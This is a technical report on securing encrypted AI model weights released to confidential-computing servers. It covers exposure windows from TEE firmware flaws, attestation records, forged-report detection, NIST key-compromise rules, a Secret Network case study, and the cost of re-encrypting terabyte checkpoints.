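AMD's release dates show only the earliest day a host could have had the fix, and they vary by product. AMD released the fix for its EPYC 9005 server processors on 26 November 2025 and for the embedded version on 13 April 2026, 138 days later. An inventory that lists a machine only as "EPYC 9005" could lead investigators to use the wrong date.

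The exposure window may not end when the fixed firmware is installed. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the SEV-SNP firmware keeps its existing state during a live update. Fabricked corrupts the table of page owners when SEV-SNP starts, so a live update may leave a corrupted table in place. It is safer to treat the window as open until the server has rebooted with the fixed firmware and the host has committed that version.

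The release log can supply this date, because each server requests the data key again after a reboot. Each chip's first report showing the fixed version, after a reboot the developer knows about, is better evidence than the hosting company's maintenance record. If a chip never appears in the log again, either its VM has run continuously since before the fix or the developer no longer uses that machine.

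Some software can erase the data key from memory once it has decrypted the weights, so the key is exposed for only minutes. This helps against an intruder who takes over the host later. It does little against someone who already controls the host, because they start the VM and know when the key is about to arrive. The plaintext weights also stay in memory for as long as the server runs.

Each flaw has its own window, even on the same machine. Giersfeld and colleagues reported BreakFAST to AMD on 26 September 2025, while Fabricked was still secret, and published it on 12 May 2026, 228 days later. No patch closes the window for physical attacks on the memory bus, which AMD and Intel (2025) both treat as out of scope. For the 100 rented machines, the windows on 12 May 2026 would look like this:

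| Flaw | Opened | Closes when | Length on 12 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | 1 September 2025 | The server reboots with the fixed firmware | 136 days, closed on 15 January |
| BreakFAST | 1 September 2025 | The server reboots with firmware that fixes BreakFAST | 253 days and still open, unless January's firmware included that fix |
| TEE.fail, on affected hardware | 1 September 2025 | The machine gives up the key | 253 days and still open |

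### What a release record has to hold

A record that says only "key released, attestation passed" is nearly useless in a review, because the policy that produced the pass didn't know about the flaw. The developer needs enough detail to apply new rules to old releases:

| Field | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Time of release, from the key service's own clock | Did the release fall inside an exposure window? |
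| Data key identifier and version | Which weight files can the key decrypt? |
| Complete attestation evidence, with certificates and GPU evidence | Would the machine have passed a check that nobody made at the time? |
| Chip identity | Which physical processor received the key, and was it in the fleet? |
| All the version fields | Did the machine have the flaw when it received the key, and could its host return to older firmware? |
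| Image measurement | Which software held the key, and did that software have a flaw of its own? |
| Provider and location | Who had the access that the attack needs? |
| Nonce and temporary public key | Which attestation belongs to which release? |

The complete evidence is the easiest item to leave out, and Fabricked shows why a developer might omit it. A developer writing a policy in 2025 had no reason to check the mitigation bit that AMD's bulletin requires on Milan. If the developer kept only the version numbers, it can't tell whether a Milan server met AMD's full condition, but with the signed report it can look up the bit months later, provided the report uses the newer format that contains it.

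Old attestation reports can also show whether the host or the VM requested them. In October 2024, AMD added a command that lets the host request an attestation report about a VM, and changed the report's privilege-level field to distinguish the host's requests from the VM's own. A key should never be released on the basis of a report that the host requested. A developer whose verifier didn't check this field can still search the stored reports for any that the host requested.

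Records of the hardware evidence and the key release may be in different systems. In NVIDIA's sequence, a verifier checks the evidence, then a separate key broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result. The verifier's log might contain the chip identity without the data key, and the broker's log the data key without the chip identity. If both logs store the nonce, the developer can match their entries. Refused requests also belong in the log, since a series of near misses may mean that someone was testing forged reports before one succeeded.

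Even a complete release log may miss some of the machines that held the key:

- **The end of each VM.** The key service sees the request for a key but not the shutdown. The developer's deployment system has to record when each VM stopped.
- **Migration.** AMD's specification allows a confidential VM to move to another server with its memory, including any data key in it, and no new key release takes place. The attestation report shows whether the VM's policy allows a migration agent, a helper VM that handles the move. The developer should check that this setting was off and that the approved image had no migration software of its own.
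- **Cached keys.** A local agent that hands out a stored data key needs its own log.

### How long to keep the records

Cloud logs often don't last as long as an exposure window. Amazon's CloudTrail, which records calls to its key service, shows the last 90 days of events unless the customer arranges longer storage. On 14 April 2026, a 90-day log would start on 14 January, so it would cover one day of the 136-day Fabricked window and none of the original releases. A log of this kind also may not contain the full attestation report, so the verifier has to store it.

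Keeping the log for a year isn't long enough either. The Hacker News reported Mior on 13 November 2026, 438 days after the first release to the rented machines. A log kept for one year would no longer have covered the first 73 days, which included all 100 original releases, so the developer couldn't have shown which machines received the key at the start.

The records are small enough to keep for as long as the weights remain valuable. If 2% of the 400 servers restart each day, the key service releases keys about 2,900 times a year. Even if certificates and GPU evidence brought each record to 100 KB, a year's records would take up less than 300 MB.

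The people who run the key service shouldn't be able to edit or delete the key-release records, because an insider could then request a key and erase the evidence. Storing the records in a separate account, where the key service can add entries but not change or delete them, would prevent this. The developer also needs dated copies of its fleet inventory, because a technician may have replaced a processor since the release. Comparing an old attestation report with today's inventory could then make a genuine machine look like an intruder.

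### Using chip identities to find forged requests

A forged attestation passes every check that the verifier ran, so the log lists the key release as ordinary. But the attestation may identify a processor that the developer has never used.

An attacker who extracts an ordinary AMD attestation key, or even the root seed behind it, can forge a report with a different measurement and possibly different versions, but the signature still leads to a certificate for that chip. Asad and colleagues explain that both the report and the certificate contain the chip's identity. If the chip came from an auction and isn't in the developer's inventory, checking the report against the inventory exposes the forgery.

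The host can hide the chip's identity with a setting in AMD's specification that fills the field with zeros in every report from the machine. The signature still comes from the chip's own key, so a developer who saved the certificate can use it to identify the chip. Otherwise, the developer can request certificates from AMD for each of the 400 chips in its inventory at the reported version and test the signature against each one. If the inventory is complete, a signature that matches none of them came from a chip outside the fleet.

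This method fails when the provider uses the VLEK, AMD's alternative signing key for cloud companies. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes the key as unique to a provider and a set of firmware versions, not to a chip. Machines of the same processor generation at the same provider can therefore share a signing key, and someone who steals it from one machine can sign reports for the others. The chip identifier in a report doesn't help, because the thief can enter any identifier, including one from the developer's inventory.

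The host can also allow only the VLEK when it starts a VM, so a developer who wants the ordinary key has to arrange that with the provider before renting. The provider must name the chip when it requests a VLEK from AMD, so it should be able to list the chips that received one. But the list would not show which chip signed a particular report.

Sources disagree about who holds the VLEK's secret. *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, says that AMD and the provider share it. AMD says that its own key service keeps the secret and sends the provider only an encrypted value for each machine. If AMD's account is right, a provider's administrators can't sign reports themselves unless they also break a machine's protection. A developer that suspects its provider should ask which description applies.

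An auditor can't tell from a VLEK certificate's start date when a machine began to use the key, because AMD creates the certificate when somebody requests it and sets the start date one day earlier. The certificate remains valid for seven years.

Intel's certificate for a machine's attestation key also contains a platform identifier, so the inventory check works for TDX too. A report signed with a key stolen through TEE.fail should still be traceable to the machine the key came from. The GPU evidence needs the same check, because an attacker may have obtained it from a different computer. A GPU that belongs to no server in the fleet, or appears in two servers at once, needs an explanation.

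### Forgeries that name the right chip

An inventory check doesn't detect a forged measurement from a machine in the fleet. If the hosting company used Fabricked on one of the 100 rented servers, that server's genuine chip would sign the false measurement.

The developer may still find signs of an attack by comparing the release log with the list of VM starts it ordered. If the host ran a genuine VM and a false one, the log should contain two releases for one start. Failed starts also cause repeated requests, so the suspicious releases are those with no matching start and no sign of a crash. This method misses a host that runs only the false VM, although that machine would then have to answer the developer's requests somehow or appear out of service.

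Inconsistent firmware versions are another clue. If a chip shows a lower committed version than it did a month earlier, either its host reinstalled old firmware or a forger copied the wrong numbers. Two VMs showing different firmware on the same chip at the same time would also be suspicious. An attacker who knows about these checks can avoid both inconsistencies, so finding none proves little.

### Memory reads leave no trace in the log

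When an attacker reads the data key from the memory of a genuine machine, the release log is the same as it would have been without an attack, because the key service sent the key to the right server, running approved software, before the theft.

Repeated attestation helps very little. A VM can request a new report at any time, so the developer could have each server attest again every hour and check for a change in the debug setting. But the VM's request travels through the hypervisor, which can delay it until the attacker has copied the memory and, as in DDRop, restored the VM's original state. A series of clean reports is therefore no evidence that the key stayed secret.

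Storage logs can sometimes show a thief downloading the encrypted weights, so a 1 TB download that matches no server start deserves investigation. The absence of such a download doesn't rule out theft by the host, which could copy the file as it crosses the host's own network.

Fabricked needs an altered BIOS, so the developer can also compare the BIOS on servers in its own building with the maker's original. Some motherboards have a separate chip that refuses any BIOS without the maker's signature, which would block an ordinary intruder. Schlüter and colleagues note that SEV-SNP doesn't interact with this protection, so the protection won't appear in an attestation report. Large cloud companies often design their own motherboards, so such a chip on a rented machine offers little protection against the company itself.

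### Sorting the releases

The developer can now put each release into one of three groups. A release is "exposed" if someone had the means and the access to take the key, whether or not anyone did.

| Group | Rule |
|---|---|
| Exposed | The machine had the flaw while it held the key, and its operator or another likely attacker had the access that the attack needs. A release also belongs here if its evidence leads to a chip outside the fleet, or if it matches no VM start and nobody can explain it. |
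| Possibly exposed | The machine had the flaw, but only an intruder could have used it. A release also belongs here if the record lacks something needed to decide, or if the vendor and researchers disagree about whether the flaw affects that processor. |
| Not exposed | The stored evidence shows unaffected hardware, or a fix that was active before the VM started. The signature must also lead to a chip in the inventory, and the attack must not allow anyone to forge these facts. |

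A missing record never counts as evidence that a machine was "not exposed". If the October log is gone, every machine that could have received the key that month goes into one of the other two groups.

Fabricked is an example of the disagreement described in the second rule. AMD's description of the flaw mentions only some Zen 5 products, but AMD also released fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4. Schlüter and colleagues tested only Zen 5 because they had no suitable motherboard for the older generations. Key releases to unpatched Zen 4 machines are therefore possibly exposed, though a developer with valuable weights could reasonably treat releases to rented ones as exposed.

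The last rule matters most for Milan, because its root seed can leak. Key releases to rented Milan servers count as exposed regardless of the version in the log, and the exposure window lasts until the server no longer holds the key. After an attack that steals signing keys, a release signed with a VLEK counts as at least possibly exposed, because the developer can't trace the signature to a chip.

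In the running example, suppose the 100 rented machines are Zen 5 servers with the ordinary attestation key, and 2% of them restart each day. The log should contain about 650 releases to them between 1 September and 14 April:

| Releases to the rented machines | Number | Group for Fabricked |
|---|---|---|
| First releases on 1 September | 100 | Exposed |
| Restarts in the next 136 days | About 272 | Exposed |
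| Restarts for the patch on 15 January | 100 | Not exposed, if the evidence shows the fix |
| Restarts from then until 14 April | About 178 | Not exposed, if the evidence shows the fix |

The developer should sort the releases by the firmware versions in the evidence and use the dates as a cross-check. A release in March that shows old firmware is exposed, whether it came from a server that the host missed or from somebody who used an unpatched machine to forge a request. Fabricked doesn't let old firmware sign as new, so on these chips a report that shows the fixed version is good evidence that the machine was patched.

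A data key gets the worst result of any of its releases. If all 400 servers used one data key, the 372 exposed releases to the rented machines expose that key for every copy in every region, however secure the developer's own building is. If the rented machines had their own data key, the developer's other key is affected only by its own releases. Whether the developer can trust an exposed key again depends on what an attacker could have done with it.

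Developers also have to repeat the sorting for each new flaw. When BreakFAST became public on 12 May, the 278 releases that followed the January patch would have moved to the exposed group unless that patch also fixed BreakFAST. A developer with complete records could sort them again in an afternoon, but one that had kept only a list marked "safe" would have to start over.

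## Whether a released key can be trusted again, and what a new key restores

In the running example, the key service released the data key 372 times to rented machines whose host could have used Fabricked to take it. Nobody has shown that the host did. The machines are now patched and the key service enforces a higher minimum version, but the key may no longer be secret. The developer must decide whether to keep using it and, if not, work out what a new key would achieve.

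### Why a patch cannot make a released key secret again

The argument against trusting the old key has four steps:

1. A data key protects the weights only while no unauthorised person has a copy of it.
2. Copying a key doesn't change it. The developer can't tell from the key, or from the file it encrypts, whether a copy exists.
3. Patching a machine or raising the minimum version limits what an attacker can copy from then on. It has no effect on a copy made earlier.
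4. The key is therefore no more trustworthy after the patch than it was on the last day of the exposure window. Only evidence about that window can make it more so.

Such evidence is often weak. Let p be the probability of a theft before anyone investigates, and q the probability that a theft would leave a trace the investigators would find. If they find nothing, the probability of a theft becomes

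p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose the developer starts with p = 5%. If the attack leaves no trace, q is 0 and the result stays at 5%, however many logs the staff read. If q is 10%, the result falls to 4.5%, and if q is 90%, it falls to 0.5%. For Fabricked, q is near 0, because a host that reads a VM's memory leaves the release log unchanged. For an interposer in the developer's own building, q could be closer to 90% if technicians open the server before the attacker removes the device. The 5% is a guess, but the developer can estimate q from the published description of an attack.

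The risk of theft depends more on how many separate parties have access to the exposed machines than on how many machines there are. One dishonest administrator might reach all 100 rented machines, so they amount to roughly one risk. If the developer had instead used five unrelated providers, each with a 2% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

### What NIST requires for compromised and suspected keys

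The standard US guidance, NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (current revision 2020), describes a compromised key in two ways. In one passage, a key is compromised when the mechanisms protecting it fail and it can no longer be trusted to provide the required security. By that description, sending the data key to a machine whose host could read its memory is already a compromise. In another passage, keys are generally compromised when an unauthorised party receives or works out the key, so the host's ability to read it would not be enough.

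NIST also defines states that a key can be in. Three of them correspond well to the groups into which the developer has sorted its past releases:

| State | What NIST allows | Releases that put a data key here |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Encryption and decryption | All "not exposed" |
| Suspended | No encryption; decryption of existing data, depending on the reason for the suspension; return to active use if that reason disappears | At least one "possibly exposed", none "exposed" |
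| Compromised | No encryption; decryption of existing data only under tight control, by people who know the risk; afterwards only destruction | At least one "exposed" |

One purpose of suspending a key is to let an organisation investigate a suspected compromise before replacing the key. A key that enters the compromised state can never return to active use, so it makes sense to suspend a doubtful key first.

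NIST's rules on suspected compromise are not entirely consistent. A suspended key becomes compromised when its confidentiality "becomes suspect or is confirmed", yet suspicion is also a reason to suspend a key. For a symmetric key in active use, NIST tells the owner to declare a compromise when the key's integrity is in doubt, and doesn't mention confidentiality. NIST doesn't explain the difference, which may be an oversight. The developer has to decide how much suspicion justifies declaring a key compromised.

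If a theft would leave no trace, an investigation can't establish that nobody took the key, but it can establish whether anybody could have. If stored attestation evidence shows that a suspect machine had the fix before it received the key, the reason for the suspension is gone and the key can return to active use. If the staff can say only that they found nothing suspicious, the reason for suspending it remains. The developer should set a deadline for settling the question and treat the key as compromised if the deadline passes.

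NIST's main prohibition is on encrypting with a compromised key. This hardly affects a weight file, because the developer encrypted it once, perhaps months ago, and servers have only decrypted it since. NIST leaves continued decryption to the organisation's own assessment of the risk, so a developer could follow the rule and still release a compromised key for months. Releasing it to the 300 servers in the developer's own building is defensible during the days needed to prepare a new file, but not permanently.

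Waiting for new guidance is unlikely to help, because the draft of the next revision of *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) keeps the rule on compromised keys almost unchanged. NIST's *Key Management* page still listed that revision as a draft in late April 2026.

### The case for trusting a key on a guarded machine

Some practitioners do not accept that a successful laboratory attack compromises every key on the same type of hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain on TEEs, explains why, for physical attacks. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An attacker using an interposer there would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a live server and retrieve the data. Several people would probably know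 about the attack, and one of them might reveal it.

On this view, a key that has only been on such machines can still be trusted, even though the TEE.fail attack works on their processors. Replacing it would take money and effort to guard against a theft that almost certainly didn't happen.

The argument depends on several conditions:

- The attack must need something that insiders can't get quietly. TEE.fail needs access to the hardware, but an administrator who already controls the hypervisor and BIOS can use Fabricked without entering the building.
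- The physical controls must have worked for the whole exposure window, including the months before anyone published the attack.
- The operator must not be the thief, or be acting under a secret legal order. The essay raises US national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. A demand for records doesn't obviously allow the government to have a server tampered with, and the author calls part of this scenario speculative, but a customer who never hears of an order can't take it into account.
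- The attack must cost more than the weights are worth to the attacker. This is the weakest condition, because interposers are cheap to build. What protects the key is the difficulty of getting in and out unnoticed.

The stricter view, that an exposed key is a compromised key, depends on three conditions. Someone with the necessary access must plausibly have wanted the weights. Otherwise, the rule would treat every key ever released as compromised, because researchers keep finding flaws that had been in the hardware for years. The theft must also be hard to detect. Finally, a new key must restore some protection. Without that protection, declaring the old key compromised would be accurate but wouldn't make the weights any safer.

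Both views depend on who had access, so they can be right about different machines. For TEE.fail and the 300 in-house servers, the guarded building is a good reason to keep the key, provided that the key service accepts only those processors. That reason does not apply to Fabricked and the rented machines, because the people the developer worries about work for the company that runs the machines, so the developer should treat that data key as compromised.

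### What each remedy does against each attacker

The value of a new key depends on what the attacker already has. In the table, "withdrawing the model" means the developer stops serving it and erases its own copies and keys.

| The attacker holds | Blocking release | Rewrapping | Re-encryption | Deleting old copies | Withdrawing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attestation key only | Stops the attack | No effect | No effect unless the developer blocks release first | No effect | Stops the attack |
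| The data key, but no ciphertext | No effect | No effect | Protects the new file, but not the old copies | Stops the attack, once a new file has replaced the old one | Stops the attack, if no copy survives |
| The data key and a copy of the ciphertext | No effect | No effect | Doesn't restore secrecy, but can stop the attacker from substituting altered weights | No effect | No effect |
| The plaintext weights | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

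Rewrapping the data key under a new master key fails in every row because none of these attackers uses the master key directly. The forger in the first row gets the key service to unwrap the data key, and the service will still do that with a new master key.

**Re-encryption alone does not stop a forger.** Someone with a stolen attestation key can request the new data key just as they could the old one, so cutting off key release has to come first. If the forger has already made a successful request, the case belongs in the second or third row.

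Deleting old copies matters as much as making a new one, because the stolen data key still opens every copy of the old file after re-encryption. In the running example, those include the copies in three regions, any earlier versions that the storage service keeps, backups, test environments and files cached on servers. The thief needs only one copy, such as a forgotten backup. But the developer can't delete the old copies until it has a new file to serve, unless it is willing to take the model offline.

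A thief who has the old key but not the encrypted weights needs only one download to be able to decrypt them. Restricting read access to the old ciphertext is therefore worth doing on the first day, well before the re-encrypted file is ready.

Withdrawing the model doesn't take it away from a thief who already has the weights, or the key and the encrypted file. In that case, withdrawal mainly harms the developer and its customers. It does work against the forger, because there is nothing left to request.

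The third row covers the most likely thief in the running example, an employee of the hosting company who could have recorded the encrypted file on the company's network. Re-encryption would protect the weights from this employee only if they took the key but didn't keep the file. It is much more useful against an outsider who obtained the key with a forged attestation but can't read the storage buckets.

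Even against a thief who has both, re-encryption has one use, which is to help prevent tampering. NIST warns that somebody with a stolen key can use it to encrypt false information. A thief who can also write to a storage bucket could therefore have servers load altered weights. A signed manifest that lists only AES-GCM tags wouldn't prevent this, because somebody who knows the key can change a chunk so that the old tag still matches. A new data key does prevent it, provided that servers refuse the old version of the file. Adding a cryptographic hash of each encrypted chunk to the signed manifest also prevents it, and would continue to do so if the new key were stolen.

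### Why leaked weights differ from a leaked password

When a password leaks, its owner can replace it, and the old one stops working. Certificates and access tokens can also be revoked, because they are useful only while some other system accepts them. Decrypted weights don't depend on another system in this way, so a thief can run them on any suitable hardware and nobody can disable the stolen copy.

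Re-encryption doesn't change the weights either. The new key protects a file containing the same trillion parameters as the old one, and the thief may already have those parameters. Only a different model gives the developer new secret weights, and how much they differ from the old ones depends on how the developer made the model.

A leak of a model's weights partly exposes every model fine-tuned from them. Fine-tuning continues training from existing weights, usually for a short time compared with the original training, so the successor stays close to its parent. Someone who stole the parent doesn't have the successor's exact behaviour, but they do have the product of the expensive original training and could fine-tune it themselves. They can also study the parent for inputs that defeat its safeguards, and some of those inputs would probably work on the successor too.

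The successor's format can make it easier to steal. Some fine-tuning methods leave the parent unchanged and store the adjustments in a small separate file, called an adapter. If the adapter in the running example were a thousandth of the model's size, it would be 1 GB. A thief who already had the parent would need to steal only that gigabyte, which a limit on outgoing data is much less likely to stop than 1 TB. The adapter should have its own data key, and the developer should release that key only to machines it trusts.

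A model trained from new random starting values is a separate secret, even if it shares the old model's architecture and much of its training data. Someone who stole the old weights may learn something about how the developer designs models, but can't derive the new weights from them. The best time to change keys, machines and access rules is therefore before the first release of a newly trained model, when there is no earlier leak of its weights to undo.

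Models also lose value as better ones appear, which limits the damage from a theft. Suppose the value of having the model halves every six months. If the thief took the data key on 1 September 2025, the day of the first release, and the developer learned of Fabricked on 14 April 2026, about 43% of that value would have remained when the developer could first respond. The loss of value limits the damage most when the theft comes late in a model's life, but with Fabricked the risk began on the first day.

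Harm from misuse may not fall as quickly. An old model can still help with a cyberattack, although a stolen copy adds less danger once anyone can download an equally capable model. Confidential information that the model memorised in training may stay sensitive for years, and attackers can still use the parent model to attack fine-tuned successors that remain in service. The developer should therefore keep the release records of retired models. NIST requires the owner to record a compromise even if somebody discovers it after the key is destroyed.

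If a new model is due within weeks, re-encrypting the old one may not be worthwhile. The developer could stop releasing the key to the exposed machines, serve the old model from its own building until the replacement is ready, and then delete every copy of the old file. If the model will be in service for another year, the case for re-encrypting it is much stronger.

### Secret Network's shared seed

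The blockchain Secret Network shows the risk of many TEEs holding the same long-lived secret. Its nodes process private transactions inside SGX, and the network derives its other keys from one secret, the consensus seed. Researchers gained access to the seed in 2022, and their website, SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, describes it as a master decryption key. Anyone with the seed could read every private transaction on the network's main chain, Secret-4, since the chain began. NIST suggests using a key that derives other keys for about a year before replacing it.

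The researchers used a processor flaw called xAPIC or ÆPIC Leak. According to The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022), Andrew Miller of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign said the team set out to test whether Secret Network was susceptible and "ended up finding the master decryption key for the whole network".

The flaw became public on 9 August 2022. Secret Network (2022) reported that the researchers notified SCRT Labs, the company that develops the network, on 3 October. On 4 October, or 5 October by SGX.Fail's account, SCRT Labs invalidated the keys that nodes use to register, about eight weeks after the flaw became public. On 2 November, an upgrade ejected the vulnerable nodes and deleted their secrets. These steps blocked further releases of the seed but didn't replace it, and the deletion couldn't remove any copy already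 taken out of a node.

SCRT Labs said it was confident that no data had leaked. About 20 machines of the vulnerable type had joined the network since the flaw became public, including all those the researchers used, and the company linked nearly all the others to operators it knew and considered harmless. It considered an offline attack using the flaw possible in theory but not plausible. Blockworks' *Secret Network Crypto Transactions Not So Secret After All* reported the researchers' warning that it was impossible to know how many people had decrypted transactions.

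The company's record of every node that joined, with its hardware type, is the kind of log that most weight developers would want. But the company can explain only "nearly all" of the machines, and its count starts on the day the flaw became public, although the flaw existed before then. Knowing who owned a machine also doesn't show what the owner did with it. The evidence makes a theft less likely, but the researchers are right that nobody can rule one out.

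In its 2022 notice, SCRT Labs said it had begun work on seed rotation, which would limit any compromise to historical data. By the autumn of 2025, version 1.22 of the network's software had replaced the seed, stopped new nodes from joining and restricted the network to a list of trusted nodes. Secret Network said it replaced the seed as a precaution and had no evidence that anyone had taken it.

The upgrade responded to WireTap, an attack published on 30 September 2025 that uses a memory interposer on third-generation Intel Xeon Scalable processors. The researchers extracted a signing key from SGX in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment. They used it to join Secret Network's test network with a forged attestation, and the network sent them its seed. According to Secret Network, they took nothing confidential from the main network. The researchers recommended that such networks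 stop letting arbitrary newcomers become trusted nodes, and the list of trusted nodes does this.

The new seed protects only transactions made after the change. A blockchain keeps its encrypted transactions in public, where nobody can delete them, so anyone who obtained the old seed already has the ciphertext or can download it. The older transactions are permanently in the third row of the table above.

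The new seed's security also depends on the people who run the trusted nodes. An operator on the list who has an affected processor in their own building could still attack it. When TEE.fail extended this type of attack to newer Intel processors four weeks later, Secret Network said its users and operators didn't need to do anything. That answer is reasonable if every operator on the list is honest, but the protection then depends more on trusting people than on the hardware.

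Rotation is less useful for weights than it was for Secret Network. The network's users keep making new transactions, so each new seed protects new secrets, but re-encrypting a weight file adds nothing new to protect. The entire model is the closest equivalent to the network's "historical data," and only the next model will contain anything the thief hasn't seen.

### Spreading a key over several kinds of TEE

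If every TEE eventually has a flaw, one answer is to split the secret so that no single TEE holds all of it. *Teedao* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that divides secrets among servers with different TEE types and refreshes the pieces regularly. Its prototype supports Intel's SGX and TDX and CSV, a TEE from the Chinese chip maker Hygon. According to the paper, the messaging service Signal already uses a simpler version of the idea, splitting its users' recovery secrets among different kinds of TEE in different clouds.

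TeeDAO uses Shamir's secret sharing. With n = 3t + 1 servers, any t + 1 shares can reconstruct the secret, while t or fewer reveal nothing about it. With four servers, t is 1, so any two shares are enough. The secret is then the value of a random straight line at zero, and each server holds one other point on the line. To refresh the shares, the servers jointly generate a second random line that passes through zero and add it to the first, which changes the shares but not the secret.

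Suppose the secret is 5, the first line is 5 + 3x and the second is 6x. With all arithmetic done modulo 17, meaning that only the remainder after division by 17 counts, the shares are:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Server 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 8 | 11 | 14 | 0 |
| Added in the refresh | 6 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| New share | 14 | 6 | 15 | 7 |

An attacker who stole both 8 and 11 before the refresh can draw the line through them and find 5. An attacker who stole 8 from server 1 before the refresh and 6 from server 2 afterwards gets 10, which is wrong. So an attacker who breaks one type of TEE this year and another next year can't recover the secret, as long as the servers refreshed in between and erased their old shares. Later refreshes don't help against someone who collected two shares from the same period, because they already have the secret.

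Refreshing is quick enough to do often. Redistributing 1,000 stored secrets took about 2.4 seconds with four TDX servers and about 36 seconds with 31. All the test machines were on one fast network, with round trips under 0.1 milliseconds, so servers spread over several clouds would probably take longer.

The protection relies on an attacker never controlling more than t of the TEEs at once, which Xu and colleagues justify by assuming that flaws in different types are unrelated. TEE.fail undermines that assumption because it works on both SGX and TDX. Even a flaw in TDX alone would have defeated the mixed groups in Xu and colleagues' performance tests, because the group of four had two TDX servers and the group of seven had three, in each case exactly enough shares to reconstruct the secret. A developer adopting the design would need to choose servers so that no flaw in a single maker's chips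 could expose t + 1 shares.

The design could suit the master key. The servers can compute with their shares without reconstructing the secret, so in principle they could unwrap a data key without assembling the master key. Xu and colleagues tested AES encryption this way, but not key release for a model. A developer that keeps its master key in a single TEE beside the model would gain the most.

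In TeeDAO, a client that reads a stored secret collects enough shares to reconstruct it, so a model server that read the data key would hold the whole key in its memory. Refreshing the shares afterwards would not affect that copy or any copy stolen from the server. The data key could stay in shares during decryption, but several servers would then have to jointly process 62.5 billion 16-byte blocks each time a machine loaded the 1 TB file, and the plaintext weights would still end up in that machine's memory.

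## Re-encrypting terabyte-scale checkpoints: methods, cost and order of work

The developer in the running example has decided to treat the data key it sent to the rented machines as compromised. Replacing that key means writing a new 1 TB file, getting it to 400 servers and finding every copy of the old one. Encryption takes a few minutes, but moving data, restarting servers and tracking down old copies take much longer. Some cryptographic methods are meant to shorten the work, but they help little against someone who kept the old key.

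### How long each layer takes

Modern server processors have instructions that run AES on several blocks at once. A patch in the Linux kernel mailing list's *crypto* thread reached 12.8 GB/s for AES-256-GCM on Intel's Sapphire Rapids server chips, with 16 KB messages. At that rate, one core would take 78 seconds to decrypt 1 TB and another 78 to re-encrypt it. *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM*, a patch to Google's BoringSSL cryptography library, reached 26.4 GB/s on an AMD Zen 5 desktop chip, which would take about half the time.

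Zen 5 server chips are probably about as fast. The Linux developer Biggers (2025) measured 35.2 GB/s on a single thread of an EPYC server processor, but with AES-XTS, a disk-encryption mode that does less work because it produces no authentication tags. He estimated 110 to 1,100 GB/s for a whole Emerald Rapids processor, depending on the number of cores.

Real jobs will run more slowly than tests on 16 KB messages, which fit in the processor's cache, because weight files have to come from main memory. Software also affects speed. A Linux patch by Biggers (2025), *VAES+AVX2 optimized implementation of AES-GCM*, sped up the cipher by as much as 74% on Zen 3. AMD claims in *Accelerating Applications with AOCL Cryptography* that its library runs AES-256-GCM 1.72 times as fast as OpenSSL on an EPYC 9755. But even a twofold difference would hardly affect the plan, because two Sapphire Rapids cores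 can keep up with storage that reads and writes at 10 GB/s.

Hashing may need more cores than encryption. If one core computes SHA-256 at 2 GB/s, hashing both the plaintext and the new ciphertext at 10 GB/s each would take ten cores. That is still a small share of a large server's cores, and the job can hash the chunks in parallel.

The table extends the running example. The archive holds 200 checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training. Each takes 12 TB because, for each parameter, it stores 4 bytes of weights and 8 bytes of optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm needs to resume. All the rates except the cipher speed are planning assumptions.

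| Layer | Data | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, on one core | 1 TB decrypted and encrypted again | 12.8 GB/s | 156 seconds |
| Storage | 1 TB read, 1 TB written | 10 GB/s | 100 seconds each way |
| Copies for the two other regions | 2 TB | 10 GB/s | 200 seconds |
| Download to one server | 1 TB | 25 Gbit/s | 320 seconds |
| Local caches on all 400 servers | 400 TB | 100 GB/s from storage in total | 67 minutes |
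| Archive | 2.4 PB | 100 GB/s | 6.7 hours each way |

For the file in service, the local caches are the largest item. If all 400 servers downloaded at full speed, they would draw 1,250 GB/s. Few storage systems could supply that, so storage is likely to limit the downloads rather than each server's network link.

Restarting the servers takes even longer. Servers with enough spare disk space can download the new file while serving requests, but each one has to restart to drop the old data key and load the model with the new one. If the developer restarts 20 servers at a time and each batch takes 15 minutes, the whole fleet takes five hours.

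The network determines how many machines the archive job needs. Moving 100 GB/s in and out takes 32 machines with 25 Gbit/s links, while the cipher would need only about 16 cores in total. If the storage system shares its 100 GB/s between reading and writing, the job takes 13 hours instead of 6.7.

### What it costs

The figures below are based on assumed prices of $0.005 per 1,000 write requests, $0.02 per GB for transfer between regions, $0.02 per GB per month for storage, $50 an hour for a model server and $2 an hour for an ordinary server. Cloud prices differ by provider, region and contract, so a developer should substitute its own.

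| Item | File in service | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Write requests, in 64 MiB chunks | $0.22 for three regions | $179 |
| Transfer between regions | $40 for two copies | $48,000 for one copy |
| Keeping the old files beside the new ones for a month | $60 | $48,000 |
| Machine time | $5,000 for 100 server-hours of restarts | About $430 for 213 machine-hours |

The computation needed to re-encrypt the file in service is cheap. Nearly all of the cost comes from expensive servers not serving customers while they restart. The developer can avoid much of this cost by spreading the restarts over a few days and combining them with planned ones, but the old key then stays in use longer. For the archive, storage and transfer cost far more than computation. Re-encrypting each copy in its own region avoids the transfer charge but requires a trusted machine there.

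Servers could also re-encrypt their local copies, which would avoid the 400 TB of downloads. If the signed manifest fixes the nonces, AES-GCM produces the same ciphertext on every server, and each server can check its result against the manifest. But each server would then hold both the old and new data keys and be able to encrypt, and a bug that encrypted different contents with the same key and nonces would break the cipher's protection. Downloading seems better unless the network is very slow.

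### Updatable encryption

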